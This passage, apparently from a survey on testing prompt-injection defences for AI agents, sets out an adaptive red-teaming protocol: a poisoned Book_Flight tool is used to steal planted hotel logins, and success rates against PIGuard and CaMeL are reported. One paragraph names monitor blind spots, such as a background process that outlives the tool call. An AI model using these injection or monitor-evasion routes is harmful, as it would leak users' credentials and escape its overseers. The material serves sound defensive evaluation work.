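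The evidence so far supports the first view for attacks that depend on wording. We still don't know how many thefts are possible within the rules that people actually write, and we won't find out by rewording the same commands further.

### How to run a sound test

For the Tokyo trip, a sound test of a defence could go like this:

1. Plant invented hotel and flight logins. Before attacking, define theft as any part of the hotel login reaching Book_Flight, including in encoded form.
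2. Run the task without an attack, with the defence off and then on. Record how often the agent completes the booking, how often it asks for approval, and what it costs.
3. Develop attacks that work on the undefended agent.
4. Give the attacker the defence's code and rules. Let it revise both the description and the replies of Book_Flight within a stated budget.
5. Run the best attacks several times on trips that the attacker hasn't seen, with the defence off and on, and publish the counts.

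*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, follows the first step by using synthetic private data and defining in advance what counts as a successful attack. The testers should also report thefts separately from unwanted payments and look for indirect leaks.

The third step guards against mistaking a broken attack for a strong defence. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a training method, reports trying an automated attacker that received no signal it could use to improve. The paper rightly does not count the failed runs as evidence of robustness, and claims only that the method resists static attacks.

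Giving the attacker full knowledge is standard practice in security, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once its design leaks. But more information doesn't help every automated attacker. When Ma and colleagues showed their attacker why its attempts had failed and how PIGuard had scored them, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because it focused on passing the filter and wrote commands that the agent was less likely to follow. Testers should therefore give the attacker different amounts of information and report the highest success rate.

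The budget should include the number of attempts, the computing power and the model behind the attacker. Doubling AutoDojo's search from six rounds to twelve raised the success rate against PIGuard only from 28.0% to 30.8%, but Kurakin and colleagues found large gains from a more capable attacker. Skilled people should also attack the defence, because they did much better than the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' contest.

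Testers also have to confirm that the defence monitors every action. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, and their analysis suggests that five of these bypass every type of control they considered that runs outside the operating system's core. One is a background process that continues after the tool call has ended. Comparing the monitor's log with the operating system's record would reveal such gaps. Toyoda and colleagues' experiments covered only four of the 15 routes, so the rest of the analysis is untested.

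Such tests are hard to repeat on new models because most researchers, fearing misuse, don't release their automated attackers. According to Kurakin and colleagues, the only reproducible open-source attacker had very little success even against the previous generation of models. A developer who relies on it could easily conclude that a weak defence is strong.

### What a proof adds

Let X be the set of all attacks open to the attacker, T the set that the testers tried, and s(x) the chance that attack x succeeds. Then

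max s(x) over T ≤ max s(x) over X

The left side is what a test measures, and a better attacker can raise it. A low value puts no upper limit on the right side, which is what matters when an attacker can choose the best attack. Nasr and colleagues conclude that when a defence survives a test, the test has only failed to prove it broken. PACE's result of 0 out of 30, for example, is compatible with a success rate of up to about 10% for attacks like those 30, and it doesn't limit the success rate of better attacks.

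A proof can cover all of X at once, under stated assumptions. If the hotel login has the right label, the software checks every call, and the code matches the design, then no injected command, however worded, can put that login in a call to Book_Flight. Similarly, *Only What You've Signed up For* argues that if CoDA's policy is sound, even an attacker who knows it can only steer the agent among the actions the policy allows.

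The assumptions can fail, and the guarantee may cover less than it seems to. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents and proves that the result satisfies defined security properties. Untrusted data can still influence which branch of a plan the system follows, so the system does not satisfy noninterference. CaMeL's interpreter can also leave a value labelled as trusted even though the value depends on an untrusted condition, and retrying after a blocked call can leak information.

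In AutoDojo's travel tasks, the static and adaptive attacks each succeeded in 7 of 140 cases against CaMeL with GPT-5.4 mini. Ma and colleagues don't explain why. These cases may lie outside CaMeL's guarantee, which doesn't cover attacks whose only effect is misleading text in an answer. Alternatively, a policy may have been wrong.

A guarantee also applies only to the version of a defence that was analysed. PACE's more permissive version withstood the 30 attacks, but it doesn't have the full guarantee.
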